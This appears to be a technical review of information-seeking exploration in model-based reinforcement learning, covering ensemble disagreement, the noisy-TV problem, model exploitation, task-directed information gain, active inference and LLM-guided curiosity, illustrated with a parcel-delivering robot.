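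Discounting can make an agent short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and updated beliefs, the door in the example is worth only 0.66 bits from where the robot stands, while five pulls of the lever are worth 0.71, so even the ideal planner starts with the lever. Whether this is a fault depends on what the discount represents. Sun and colleagues interpret it as the chance that the agent will have to leave the environment at each step. A robot with a 10% chance of removal per step is right to take the nearer information first. If a designer chose 0.9 only to make the calculation stable, the robot would behave the same way without that justification.

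Joseph and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99. If every future step brought the same reward, the first 15 steps would make up only 14% of the total. The other 86% has to come from the critic's estimate of later reward. The critic learns from the rewards in each rollout and its own estimates for later states, so over successive rollouts, later rewards can affect its estimates for earlier states.

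An agent with rollouts of 15 steps can set off for a place much further away. Suppose an unopened door lies 40 steps from the lobby, along a corridor that the agent has walked before. Some rollouts start from stored states near the door and reach it, so the critic's estimates for those states rise. Rollouts that start further back then end in states with high estimates, which raises the estimates for their starting states too. After enough training, the estimate for the lobby also rises, and the agent can head for the door from there.

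Every rollout begins at a state from the agent's stored experience, so the agent can imagine at most 15 steps beyond the places it has been. Past that point, the critic can only extrapolate. The critic's estimates along the corridor also stay too high for a while after the agent opens the door.

In Conditional Information Gain, the reward at each step depends on the earlier steps in the rollout, but the critic receives only the latent state, not the list of steps whose disagreement the reward has subtracted. Its estimate of the reward beyond the rollout can therefore include information the rollout has already covered, unless the latent state retains enough about the earlier steps.

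### Errors that build up

Each imagined step starts from the result of the one before, so mistakes accumulate. If a model predicted each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, a 15-step rollout would be entirely correct 46% of the time and a 50-step rollout only 8%.

How much this matters depends on the environment. Shyam and colleagues' networks were not good enough to train task policies in Ant Maze, but the same kind of networks worked in Half Cheetah, where the policies for running and flipping trained on imagined episodes of 100 steps. Little and Sommer measured the effect of an imperfect model by giving one planner the true transition probabilities for choosing its route. The planner still had to learn those probabilities for itself to reduce its measured ignorance. It did better than the ordinary planner only in the mazes, and the improvement was small compared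 with planning's advantage over greedy choice. So in worlds of up to 36 states, an unfinished model was good enough for planning ten steps ahead.

Schultheis and colleagues designed their score to account for model error. Ideally, they write, only the uncertainty at the end of the path would count. But real trajectories soon diverge from planned ones, so they reward the agent at every step, which encourages it to reach informative states early. Model error therefore reduces how far ahead the agent effectively looks, even when its plan is more than 100 steps long.

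An exploring agent also heads for the places where its model is least reliable. It can plan a long walk to an unopened door if it knows the corridor, because its model predicts the whole route well. Past the door, the networks' predictions diverge, and the rest of the plan is largely guesswork. Joseph and colleagues' reward approximation is loosest in unexplored regions, but they argue that this does little harm because the policy has little basis for fine choices between paths there. In these designs, a longer horizon mainly helps the agent cross familiar ground to reach unexplored places.

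## What misleads an agent that plans toward information?

A planner goes wherever its score is highest, including places where the score is wrong. The best-known cause of a wrong score is noise.

### The noisy television

Suppose someone leaves a television showing static in the robot's building. Nobody can predict the next picture from the last one, so an agent rewarded for prediction error earns a high reward for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. Expected information gain should avoid it, because once every candidate model has learned that static is random, they all make the same prediction and the score is zero, as it was for the lift.

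Mazzaglia and colleagues tested this with the underpowered car in a valley. They added an extra action, a kind of remote control, that randomly changes a number. In one version, the car freezes while the agent uses the remote. In the other, it keeps rolling without engine power. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share each agent reached, averaged over eight runs. All the agents were reactive, so the test compares scores, not planning.

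| Reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak's prediction error | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| VIME's information gain | 90% | 69% | 84% |
| Mazzaglia and colleagues' own reward | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| None (random actions) | 15% | 12% | 13% |

Their own reward measures how far each new observation shifts a single model's estimate of a hidden variable behind the next state. The agent that followed ensemble disagreement lost 24% of its coverage in the first noisy version and 15% in the second. The agent that moved at random lost almost the same proportions, 23% and 16%, because using the remote takes up steps that could have moved the car. Most of the loss for disagreement may therefore also come from wasted steps rather than from attraction to noise. Wasted steps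 can't explain why the agent that followed prediction error lost 69% and 81%.

Random network distillation did badly too, although its bonus for watching a coin toss should fade once both faces are familiar. A separate test used handwritten digits, which vary far more than the two faces of a coin. An image of a 0 always led to a 1, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, both transitions should earn about the same reward, as they did with disagreement and with the reward of Mazzaglia and colleagues. Random network distillation and Pathak's curiosity kept giving a higher reward for the random transition.

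Shyam and colleagues ran a similar test on MAX by putting a random state at the left end of their chain, next to where the agent starts. Whatever the agent did there, it was equally likely to stay put or to move one place to the right. They argue that an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep returning, because the random state is much closer than any unexplored state. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. Its networks had learned that the outcome was random, but their estimates of the odds depended on the samples each had trained on.

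Small differences of this kind can add up. Suppose three networks put the chance of staying in the trap at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a disagreement of only 0.019 bits. MAX keeps its beliefs fixed while planning, so it counts that disagreement again on every visit, and a plan that returns to the trap 40 times scores 0.77 bits. An untried action at the far end, where one confident network contradicts the other two, scores 0.92 bits, but few imagined rollouts get that far.

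Shyam and colleagues also added slight noise to the movements of their simulated robots, and they blame it for the poor results of the reactive agent rewarded for prediction error, but they report no noise-free run. The reactive version of MAX, whose score largely discounts noise, was also slow in the maze, so noise probably explains only part of the poor results.

Planning toward information still misleads an agent if its score counts noise as information. In the prediction problem that Caron and colleagues studied, total entropy was highest in the noisiest region even though the model had ample data there, so a planner rewarded for total entropy would head for the noise. Planning can make the problem worse, because a planner with a bad score can seek out a noisy television from far away, while a reactive agent gets stuck only after coming across one.

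### What the theory promises

The same fault appeared in the theory of *knowledge-seeking agents*, idealised, uncomputable agents whose only goal is to learn which environment they are in. Orseau proposed them in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as a way to explore a world completely without a teacher. The early versions seek observations that their beliefs make improbable. That works in a world without randomness, where an observation that was uncertain beforehand always rules out some hypothesis. Static can be improbable without ruling out any. If a television shows one of a million equally likely pictures, every glance is worth about 20 bits to such an agent, however often it looks, while the storeroom door is worth at most 1 bit. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes this agent as distracted by noise when it should be telling environments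 apart.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces improbability with expected information gain. It shows that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The agent may still watch the static for a while, because it has to learn that it is random. The most general version of this agent weighs every computable environment exactly, which no real program can do.

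Caron and colleagues bring the promise closer to practice with their proof that the information-gain reward shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. If a designer adds this reward to a task reward, the distortion it causes also fades, and the agent's estimates converge to those for the task alone. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment. The fading can be slow, however. For one standard kind of model, the reward shrinks at a rate of

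$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the state and action together, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the environment's behaviour is. With $\alpha=2$ and four dimensions, the agent needs 16 times as much data to halve the reward. With 20 dimensions, it needs about 4,100 times as much.

The proof also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. MAX and Plan2Explore use ensembles instead, and ensemble disagreement can be too high or too low.

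### Disagreement that more data does not settle

Networks can disagree because of how they were built. Young analyses models that fit a fixed set of data exactly, the case closest to a standard ensemble. The variance of their predictions at a point $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is here the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that the training data leave undetermined. Training never changes the weights that deal with that part, so each model keeps its random starting values there. In experiments, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%. It contains no term for how much there is to learn, and doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the disagreement.

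This matters less to a pure explorer, because changing $\alpha$ does not change the ranking of places, and the score is still zero wherever the data settle the answer. MAX even relied on random starting weights for its disagreement in the chain. The scale matters when a program weighs disagreement against something else, such as a task reward or the noise estimate in Joseph's Conditional Information Gain.

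Slow training causes a different error, because the agent treats disagreement between models that haven't converged as something to explore. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) used ensemble disagreement as a bonus for an agent learning a set of distinct skills. On Atari games, ensembles of networks with hidden layers never converged. Ensembles of 40 linear models did, but larger ensembles took longer. Convergence was difficult partly because the ensemble's input came from another network that was still learning, so the input kept changing even when the agent's experience stayed the same. Plan2Explore's predictors also have hidden layers and read the latent states of a world model that is still training. Its results show that this can work, but the agent would be rewarded for any disagreement left over from drift.

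Networks that are too small for their environment also mislead the agent. If none of them can represent how a revolving door moves, each may learn a different approximation, and their predictions will keep differing however often the robot walks through. The door then acts like a noisy television for the robot, although its motion is perfectly predictable. A reactive agent with the same score would linger at the door too, but a planner would also make special trips to it.

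### Agreement where no network has data

Agreement among the networks can be just as misleading. Suppose the robot has opened 40 doors, and every one opened inward. All its networks may predict that the next door opens inward, although none has data about that door. Their disagreement is close to zero, so the planner assigns almost no expected information gain to going there, even if the door opens outward onto a staircase.

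Young proves that disagreement between models can vanish while real uncertainty remains. This happens when the models train on a very large number of sample problems and learn the best average answer. For example, suppose several networks train on records from thousands of office buildings, half of which keep their storerooms locked. In a new building, the best prediction for the storeroom door is 0.5, so all the networks predict 0.5 and do not disagree. Yet a single push would show whether the door is locked, giving 1 bit of information. In Young's experiments, the measured disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

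MAX and Plan2Explore train on one environment at a time, so this proof does not apply to them directly. But the networks in an ordinary ensemble can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process data made up of linked nodes, and found that they converged to very similar predictions despite different starting weights. In classification tasks, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. When the test data came from a different distribution, the errors grew but the networks still agreed, and the ensemble improved on a single network by less than 3%.

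Larger networks may make false agreement worse, even though they address limited capacity. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty does not fall steadily as training data increase, and that it collapses as networks grow. It should rise with network size, because a more flexible network can fit the same data in more ways. The cause is unknown, and the experiments covered only simple networks. None of these studies involved an exploring agent, so it is unclear how often false agreement keeps a planner away from something worth learning.

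Prediction error has one advantage here. If an agent rewarded for prediction error goes through the odd door by accident, it gets a reward for the surprise and learns to return. An agent rewarded for disagreement gets no reward for the surprise, so it will go back only if its retrained networks disagree about what lies beyond the door.

### Steering toward the model's mistakes

A planner picks the imagined route with the highest score, so it tends to pick routes whose scores are mistakenly high. If all the routes are really worth the same, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the best of 10 routes will look 0.15 bits better than it is on average, and the best of 1,000 will look 0.32 bits better. A more thorough search therefore produces a larger overestimate. This is called *model exploitation*. Shyam and colleagues describe its usual form, in which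 a strong search for reward finds places where the model is wrong, and the resulting policy fails in the real environment.

An information-seeking planner can also be misled by rollouts that reach physically impossible states. For example, the world model may wrongly predict that the robot can roll through a wall. The networks have no data about the states that follow, so they are likely to disagree there, which gives the plan a high score and leads the robot to drive into the wall.

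Shyam and colleagues argue that exploration can itself reduce the problem. The networks disagree where the environment is hard to learn, so MAX collects more data there and the models improve. In the example, the robot hits the wall, the networks retrain on the collision, and the next plan goes elsewhere. The trip would have been wasted for a planner seeking parcels, but it corrects the explorer's model. They also trained their policies with soft actor-critic, partly because a policy that keeps its actions varied is less able to exploit a model's errors.

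The argument requires that the visit changes the model. A visit will not help if the networks are too small to represent the wall or if the outcome is random. The argument also doesn't cover mistakes that keep the robot away. If every network wrongly predicts that a door is locked, no plan goes through it, and no data arrive to correct the prediction. Plan2Explore also does not retrain during an episode, so its policy could send the robot into the same wall many times before the model is updated. If the robot drives down a stairwell, it may not be able to use what it learned.

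A reactive agent is not misled by impossible states, because it scores only steps it has taken, though its value function can still overrate actions it has rarely tried. In the published simulations, the benefits of planning outweighed the risk of pursuing impossible states, since MAX beat a reactive version of itself in the maze and on flipping, but collisions cause no damage in those simulators.

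### Comparing predictions with and without an observation

Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a single sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, could replace the ensemble. They trained the model on records from many sampled environments, in which actions were random, and then froze its weights. In a new environment, the frozen model learns only from the record of actions and observations in its input, a process known as *in-context learning*. Ordinary learning progress requires retraining a model after each observation. With a frozen model, the program can instead hide one observation from the input and measure how much worse the later predictions become:

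$$r_t=\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\Big[\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'})-\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'\setminus t})\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's prediction, $s_{t'}$ is a later observation, $h_{t'}$ is the record before it, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the same record without observation $t$.

The impossibility proof covers this reward too, so in at least one environment its average differs from the expected information gain. The average reward equals the expected information gain plus one unwanted term and minus another. The added term measures how much an observation helps to predict the next one when the rules of the environment are already known. For example, suppose a robot watches a television that picks programmes at random but shows each for two minutes. The current picture helps to predict the next one, so the reward is positive even though the robot has learned nothing about how televisions work.

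That term disappears in settings that resemble a series of separate experiments, where each result depends only on the action and the hidden rules. The subtracted term remains and makes the reward too low, but it shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. The frozen model can also compute learning progress in these settings, but that measure is too high.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards, along with plain surprise, in three such settings:

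- estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisy in some regions;
- the code-breaking game Mastermind;
- Alchemy, a puzzle in which the agent works out how potions transform stones.

In the two puzzles without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as training directly on the task. With noise, it did worse than random actions in all three settings. In the function task, the quality of the collected data fell during training while the surprise reward rose. Learning progress and the new reward remained effective in every noisy setting.

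The method cannot yet replace a planner's score, because the policies learned by trial and error over many sampled environments and the program calculated the rewards only after each trajectory ended. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that a model trained on random actions may predict badly once a policy starts choosing informative ones, as a curious agent does.

### People and the random images

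People are also drawn to randomness. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, analysed how 57 people clicked through a network of 61 images to find a prize five times. Three of the images were prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person could reach only one. Along the way, one action led into a group of 50 images, where two of the three actions jumped to another image at random and the third led back out.

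People whose prize was worth 2 francs kept exploring the random images, and their searches got no shorter over the last four rounds. This was partly reasonable, since they knew better prizes existed. But some people who had found the 4-franc prize also kept exploring them. Maps the participants drew afterwards were much more accurate than chance, so a poor grasp of the layout does not explain their behaviour.

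Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the clicks. Three had an intrinsic reward (for novelty, information gain or surprise), and the fourth had none. Novelty fitted best by a wide margin, and information gain came second. In simulations, an ideal information-seeking agent explored the random part less as it learned the structure, but most people did not. The fitted model has about 30 parameters, and the researchers treat it as a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in people's minds. All four algorithms combined planning through a learned model with trained habits, so the simulated novelty-seekers could plan ahead, but they still kept returning to the random images.

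## Should the agent seek all information or only what a task needs?

MAX and Plan2Explore reward an agent for learning anything its models do not yet predict. Once the robot has parcels to deliver, much of what it could learn about the building is irrelevant, but it can still have good reason to explore, even without a reward for information.

### Exploring without a reward for information

Suppose the owner gives the robot one point for each parcel that arrives on time. The robot knows that the ramp gets a parcel there on time eight times in ten. A new goods lift either always gets it there on time or never does, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. Researchers call this kind of choice a *two-armed bandit*, after slot machines.

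With one parcel left, the ramp is worth 0.8 points on average and the lift 0.5, so the robot takes the ramp. With ten left, using the ramp throughout is worth 8 points. If the robot tries the lift first, one ride shows whether it works. Half the time it does, and the robot earns 10 points. Otherwise the robot loses the first parcel and sends the other nine by the ramp, for 7.2 points. The average is 8.6, so the robot tries the lift. By the same calculation, trying the lift first is better whenever more than four parcels remain.

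This robot has no curiosity reward, but it tries the lift because the result will improve its later choices. It can foresee this only if its planning accounts for how the result will change its beliefs. A planner with the same task reward but fixed beliefs values the lift at 0.5 for every parcel and never tries it. A robot rewarded only for information takes the lift because the first ride gives 1 bit and the ramp gives none. It does so even with the last parcel, when the result can't improve any later choice.

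Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) point out in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that a Bayes-adaptive planner never labels an action as exploring or exploiting. How much it explores depends partly on its discount factor. If the robot had an endless supply of parcels, the lift would be worth trying only if the discount factor were above 0.75.

In a test on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, such a planner meets one mushroom at a time, described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour, and either eats it or ignores it. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points and eating a poisonous one loses 15. About half are edible, so eating at random loses roughly 4.6 points per mushroom on average. The planner gained points overall even when it started with no examples, although its statistical model was only a rough guess at how mushrooms vary. Thompson sampling, a popular shortcut that draws one hypothesis from the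 agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, did worse with the same model.

Guez and colleagues also use an example to show why the shortcut can fail. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, but doesn't know which. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders back and forth, and takes about 100 steps on average to reach either end when each is ten steps away. A Bayes-adaptive planner picks a direction and reaches an end in ten steps. Exact planning of this kind takes too much computation, so Guez and colleagues used a search that samples possible futures.

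### One model for every task, or too many facts

A planner with only a task reward has no reason to explore before someone sets the task. An information-seeking agent can explore before then, and the model it learns may be useful for tasks nobody had in mind. This is why Plan2Explore's cheetah could learn to run backward, while data from an agent trained only to run forward did not help with that task. Peterson and Verstynen (2021) go further in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, arguing that exploration should always be learning for its own sake, even in animals that have to find food.

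The argument for seeking all information is strongest in a small environment, where a curious agent can learn everything, including whatever a later task needs. In a large environment, there is always more to learn. A robot could measure the grip of every floor tile and gain information from each measurement. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in front of a desk that spends its time hitting the surface at various speeds, although any likely task would involve the drawer or the objects on top.

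Seeking useless information can also lower an agent's payouts. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) describes three slot machines with average payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Pulling any machine is equally informative, so an agent that seeks information about its environment keeps pulling the third, though a few pulls are enough to show that it is the worst. If the agent divides 3,000 pulls evenly, it loses about 1,600 points by using 1,000 of them on the third machine instead of the first. An agent that cares about payouts would concentrate on telling the first two apart.

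### Information about the best route

An agent can avoid useless facts by seeking information about the solution to its task. *An experimental design perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* (Mehta and Neiswanger, 2022) describes a method that looks for the additional data point that would most improve the agent's solution. The agent could request data from any state. In *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022), it no longer can, so it has to plan a route to the data.

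The agent samples several world models from its beliefs and works out the best route for the task in each one. These routes are its guesses at the true best route, $\tau^*$. It then scores each path it might explore by

$$H(S'\mid D)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\big[H(S'\mid D,\tau^*)\big]$$

where $D$ is the data so far and $S'$ stands for the states the agent would meet along the path. The first term is the agent's present uncertainty about those states, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the best route. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring path, updates its model and plans again. When exploration ends, it plans for the task reward alone.

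For a robot delivering parcels, the storeroom door would score zero if no sampled route went through it and it had no bearing on the places along those routes. MAX would still score it at 0.531 bits.

Mehta and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control problems, two of them based on controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. They counted how many steps each agent needed to perform as well as a planner with a perfect model. The first three agents in the table share the same model and planner and differ only in what they plan toward. The fourth, soft actor-critic, learns without a world model.

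| Steps needed (median of five runs) | Information about the best route | Information about the whole environment | Task reward only | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 | 7,000 |
| Cart-pole | 131 | 161 | 201 | 32,000 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 | 12,000 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | 30,000 |
| Robot arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 | 23,000 |

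In 2022, Mehta and colleagues reported that their method needed half as many samples as strong exploration methods and 200 times fewer than methods without a model. In their experiments, seeking information about everything worked better than seeking reward alone on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, but worse on the plasma pressure and robot arm tasks.

Another version added up the information from each step separately, as MAX does, instead of scoring the path as a whole. It needed more steps on all five problems, so double counting information hurts a task-directed explorer too.

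The method takes a lot of computation and relies on a Gaussian process, and the state in the largest problem tested had only ten dimensions. The agent also knew the reward function from the start. Its model was the most accurate of those compared at the points the task required, but not across the whole environment. Similarly, Mehta and Neiswanger found that the earlier method's model was less accurate at randomly chosen points than the model of a rival method that sought general uncertainty. If the owner gave the robot a new job, it would have to explore again. The choice between the two kinds of information therefore depends largely on whether the designer knows the task in advance.

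### Exploration potential

Leike's answer to the three slot machines is to measure what the agent has left to learn in units of reward. *Exploration potential* is

$$\mathrm{EP}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\Big|V_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}-\hat V^{\pi_\nu^*}\Big|$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over the environments the agent might be in, $w(\nu)$ is the probability the agent gives to each, and $\pi_\nu^*$ is the best policy for that environment. $V$ is the policy's true value there, and $\hat V$ is the agent's current estimate of that value.

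In the parcel example, if the lift works, the best policy is to use it and earn 1 point per parcel. The robot's estimate for that policy is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If the lift does not work, the best policy is to use the ramp, and the robot's estimate of 0.8 is already correct. Weighting each case by one half gives an exploration potential of 0.25, which one ride reduces to zero. If a working lift delivered on time at most seven times in ten, the ramp would be the best choice in either case, and the exploration potential would be zero from the start. The robot could still learn from a ride whether the lift works, but this would not change what it does.

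Leike proves that if the exploration potential falls to zero, an agent that then follows its best estimates comes to act optimally. The reverse also holds if each environment has a single clearly best policy. Information gain about the best policy has the same two properties, but it is measured in bits, which makes it harder to weigh against reward.

### How much is a bit worth?

The usual weighted sum of task reward and information gain is another compromise, but in the parcel example no fixed weight gives the right choice both with one parcel left and with ten. Suppose a planner with fixed beliefs receives $\beta$ points per bit. It scores the lift at $0.5+\beta$ and the ramp at 0.8, however many parcels remain, so it risks its last parcel on the lift if $\beta$ is above 0.3 and never tries the lift if $\beta$ is below 0.3.

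Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, let the program tune the weight during training. They start from *Boltzmann exploration*, in which the agent picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, and add information gain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}+I(s,a)\Big)$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $I$ is the information it should provide, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. When $\alpha$ is low, the agent chooses actions by their estimated value. When it is high, the agent chooses informative actions where ordinary Boltzmann exploration would choose almost at random. Sukhija and colleagues prove that in bandit problems the agent's average loss per pull, compared with always choosing the best arm, shrinks toward zero. In simulated robot control, using either joint readings or images, their agents outperformed every other method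 they tested. These agents use the learned model only to calculate the information reward, not to plan, so the results support the combined reward but are not evidence about planning.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, gives reward and information a common unit. It grew out of the *free energy principle*, which describes living things as if they minimised surprise. Surprise is hard to compute, so the theory uses *variational free energy*, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. To choose actions, an agent minimises the *expected free energy* of a plan:

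$$G=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\big]$$

The first term is goal value. The designer writes the agent's goals as a probability distribution $\tilde p$ over observations $o$ that gives desired observations the highest probability. The second term is expected information gain about the hidden state $s$, where $q$ is the agent's belief.

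Suppose the robot's preferences give probability 0.9 to a parcel arriving on time and 0.1 to its arriving late. The ramp's goal value is then 0.95 bits higher than the lift's. This is less than the 1 bit of information the robot gains from a lift ride, so it takes the lift. If the preferences are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the ramp's advantage grows to 1.99 bits and the robot takes the ramp. The strength of the preferences therefore acts as the weight on goal value relative to information.

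De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, point out that removing the goal term leaves Lindley's design of experiments. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* distinguishes two kinds of information in active inference. An agent can seek clear observations to find out what state the world is in, or uncertain outcomes to learn how the world works. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) adds a third kind, information about which of several models is right. In its simulations of rule discovery, agents that did not seek this third kind still could not decide between two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials.

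The theory's supporters present curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from their starting point. When they extended it to future observations in what they consider the natural way, the penalty fell on information gain, so an agent minimising the extended version would avoid learning. Expected free energy equals this extended version minus the expected information gain, so the information-seeking comes from how expected free energy is defined. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) adds that, without an established link between the two free energies, nobody can claim that an agent minimising one also minimises the other.

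De Vries and colleagues reply by changing the agent's model but not variational free energy. They add *epistemic priors*, extra factors that make informative plans more probable. They prove that minimising variational free energy in the usual way then yields expected free energy plus a complexity penalty. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) builds on this result, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends it to agents that are still learning their model's parameters. The proof is useful to engineers because it lets one procedure handle perception and planning. It is a weaker answer to Millidge and colleagues, because the epistemic priors have exactly the form needed to produce the information terms, so curiosity is still an assumption, now built into the model.

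A second objection is that the agent may seek the wrong amount of information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that an agent minimising expected free energy plans with fixed beliefs, and that the information term partly compensates for this. Wei proves a smaller upper bound on the agent's losses, relative to the Bayes-adaptive ideal, than on the losses of the same planner without the term. A smaller bound does not guarantee smaller losses, and the proof assumes that every step provides at least 2.9 bits of information, far more than the storeroom door does.

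Wei also warns that information may "distract" the agent from its task unless its preferences are strong enough. The parcel robot shows that strong preferences don't fully solve this problem. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 it risks its last parcel on the lift, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it never tries the lift, even with ten parcels left. A later, "sophisticated" version of active inference plans with updated beliefs. A planner that does this already explores as much as the task justifies, so the information term, which this version keeps, may make it explore too much.

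In practice, active inference can resemble the methods in earlier sections. For example, the agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement for its information term. In some simple models, the term has no effect because the agent learns the same amount wherever it goes. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that this happens when the environment is linear and the noise is the same everywhere.

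Mehta and colleagues compared their method with an agent based on a variant of expected free energy. That agent solved two of the five problems, taking 800 steps on the pendulum and 300 on plasma pressure, while their method took 21 and 46 steps. The two agents did not use the same model and planner, so the gap cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

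When no task exists yet, a designer can still guess which facts are likely to matter. SENSEI, a method by Sancaktar and colleagues, gets that guess from GPT-4, which was trained largely on human writing. SENSEI first uses Plan2Explore to collect images of the environment. GPT-4 then picks the more interesting image from each of many pairs, and a small network learns from these choices to score images. The agent's world model learns to predict the score, so the agent can judge imagined states without querying GPT-4 again.

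The exploration reward is this interest score plus weighted ensemble disagreement. The weight is low while the agent is in an uninteresting state and rises once it reaches an interesting one, so the agent goes to a key first and then experiments with it.

SENSEI explored two dungeon games without any task reward, with ten runs of each. The agent needs a key to open a door or a chest in these games, and SENSEI used the key and completed the games more often than Plan2Explore. On a simulated desk, with three runs, SENSEI handled most objects more often than Plan2Explore or random network distillation. Plan2Explore mainly stretched its robot arm, and random network distillation mostly hit the buttons in the middle. SENSEI did about as well when GPT-4 wrote the description of the desk itself.

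In later tasks, an agent that started from SENSEI's world model learned to win both games faster than one that started from Plan2Explore's model or from scratch. Starting from Plan2Explore's model was not consistently better than starting from scratch, which supports the worry about useless facts.

Rewarding interest alone did not work either. When Sancaktar and colleagues removed disagreement from the reward, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then hovered beside it, because standing there with the key scored as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode. The agent needed a reward for uncertainty to try something new.

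SENSEI's preferences depend on the images GPT-4 ranks. Sancaktar and colleagues found that the method partly reinforces whatever the first round of exploration favoured. They also found that GPT-4 judged less well when objects hid one another, so the researchers gave it a second camera angle. A more accurate judge improved exploration in their tests, which suggests that better vision models would help.

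Other researchers have brought the two ideas closer together. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, and a memory to guide exploration. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives agents built on such models a curiosity reward. But a model trained on human writing may not choose what to learn next as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models and people chose different goals when directing their own learning.

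## Is the information-seeking deliberate?

A robot that drives straight to an unopened door may have just worked out that the door is worth trying, or it may be repeating a routine it learned in training. An observer can't tell which from a single trip. One narrow, testable definition of "deliberate" separates the two cases. The agent must compute its choice when it acts, based on the information it predicts each option would bring, and the choice must change as soon as those predictions change.

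### The rat and the lever

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes their standard method, *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and tests whether it keeps pressing when the lever no longer delivers anything. A goal-directed rat presses less because it no longer wants the food, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. The experimenter withholds the food during the test because otherwise even a habitual rat could eventually learn that pressing isn't worthwhile. Rats are often goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training.

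*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) uses "deliberative" as another word for goal-directed control. An animal shows this control when it changes its behaviour because an action's result has changed, or because a change in its own state has altered what the result is worth. Researchers usually model goal-directed control as planning with a learned model, and habit as learning the value of actions without one. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) warns that the same action can come from either kind of control or from both, and that some recent theories attribute habits to repetition rather than learned values.

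For an agent rewarded for information, learning takes the place of the meal. Once the robot knows how the storeroom door behaves, another visit has almost no value. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) argues that curiosity in an agent that values its own gain in knowledge depends on devaluation, and therefore on goal-directedness.

The robot's owner could run the full test. Suppose the robot has learned to head for the storeroom door, worth 0.531 bits, and to ignore a cupboard worth 0.1 bits. The owner switches off the motors and trains the world models on a recording of twenty pushes at the storeroom door until their predictions about it agree. Then the owner freezes all learning, puts the robot back in the lobby and watches where it goes. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that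 an experimenter can copy a trained machine exactly. A copy of the robot that never received the recording can therefore serve as a perfect control, which is impossible with rats.

### How the designs should respond

On the chain of 50 states, MAX searches its current models before every move. A robot built this way would calculate that the storeroom is now worth almost nothing and go to the cupboard on its first trip. The same should hold for robot controllers that replan at every step.

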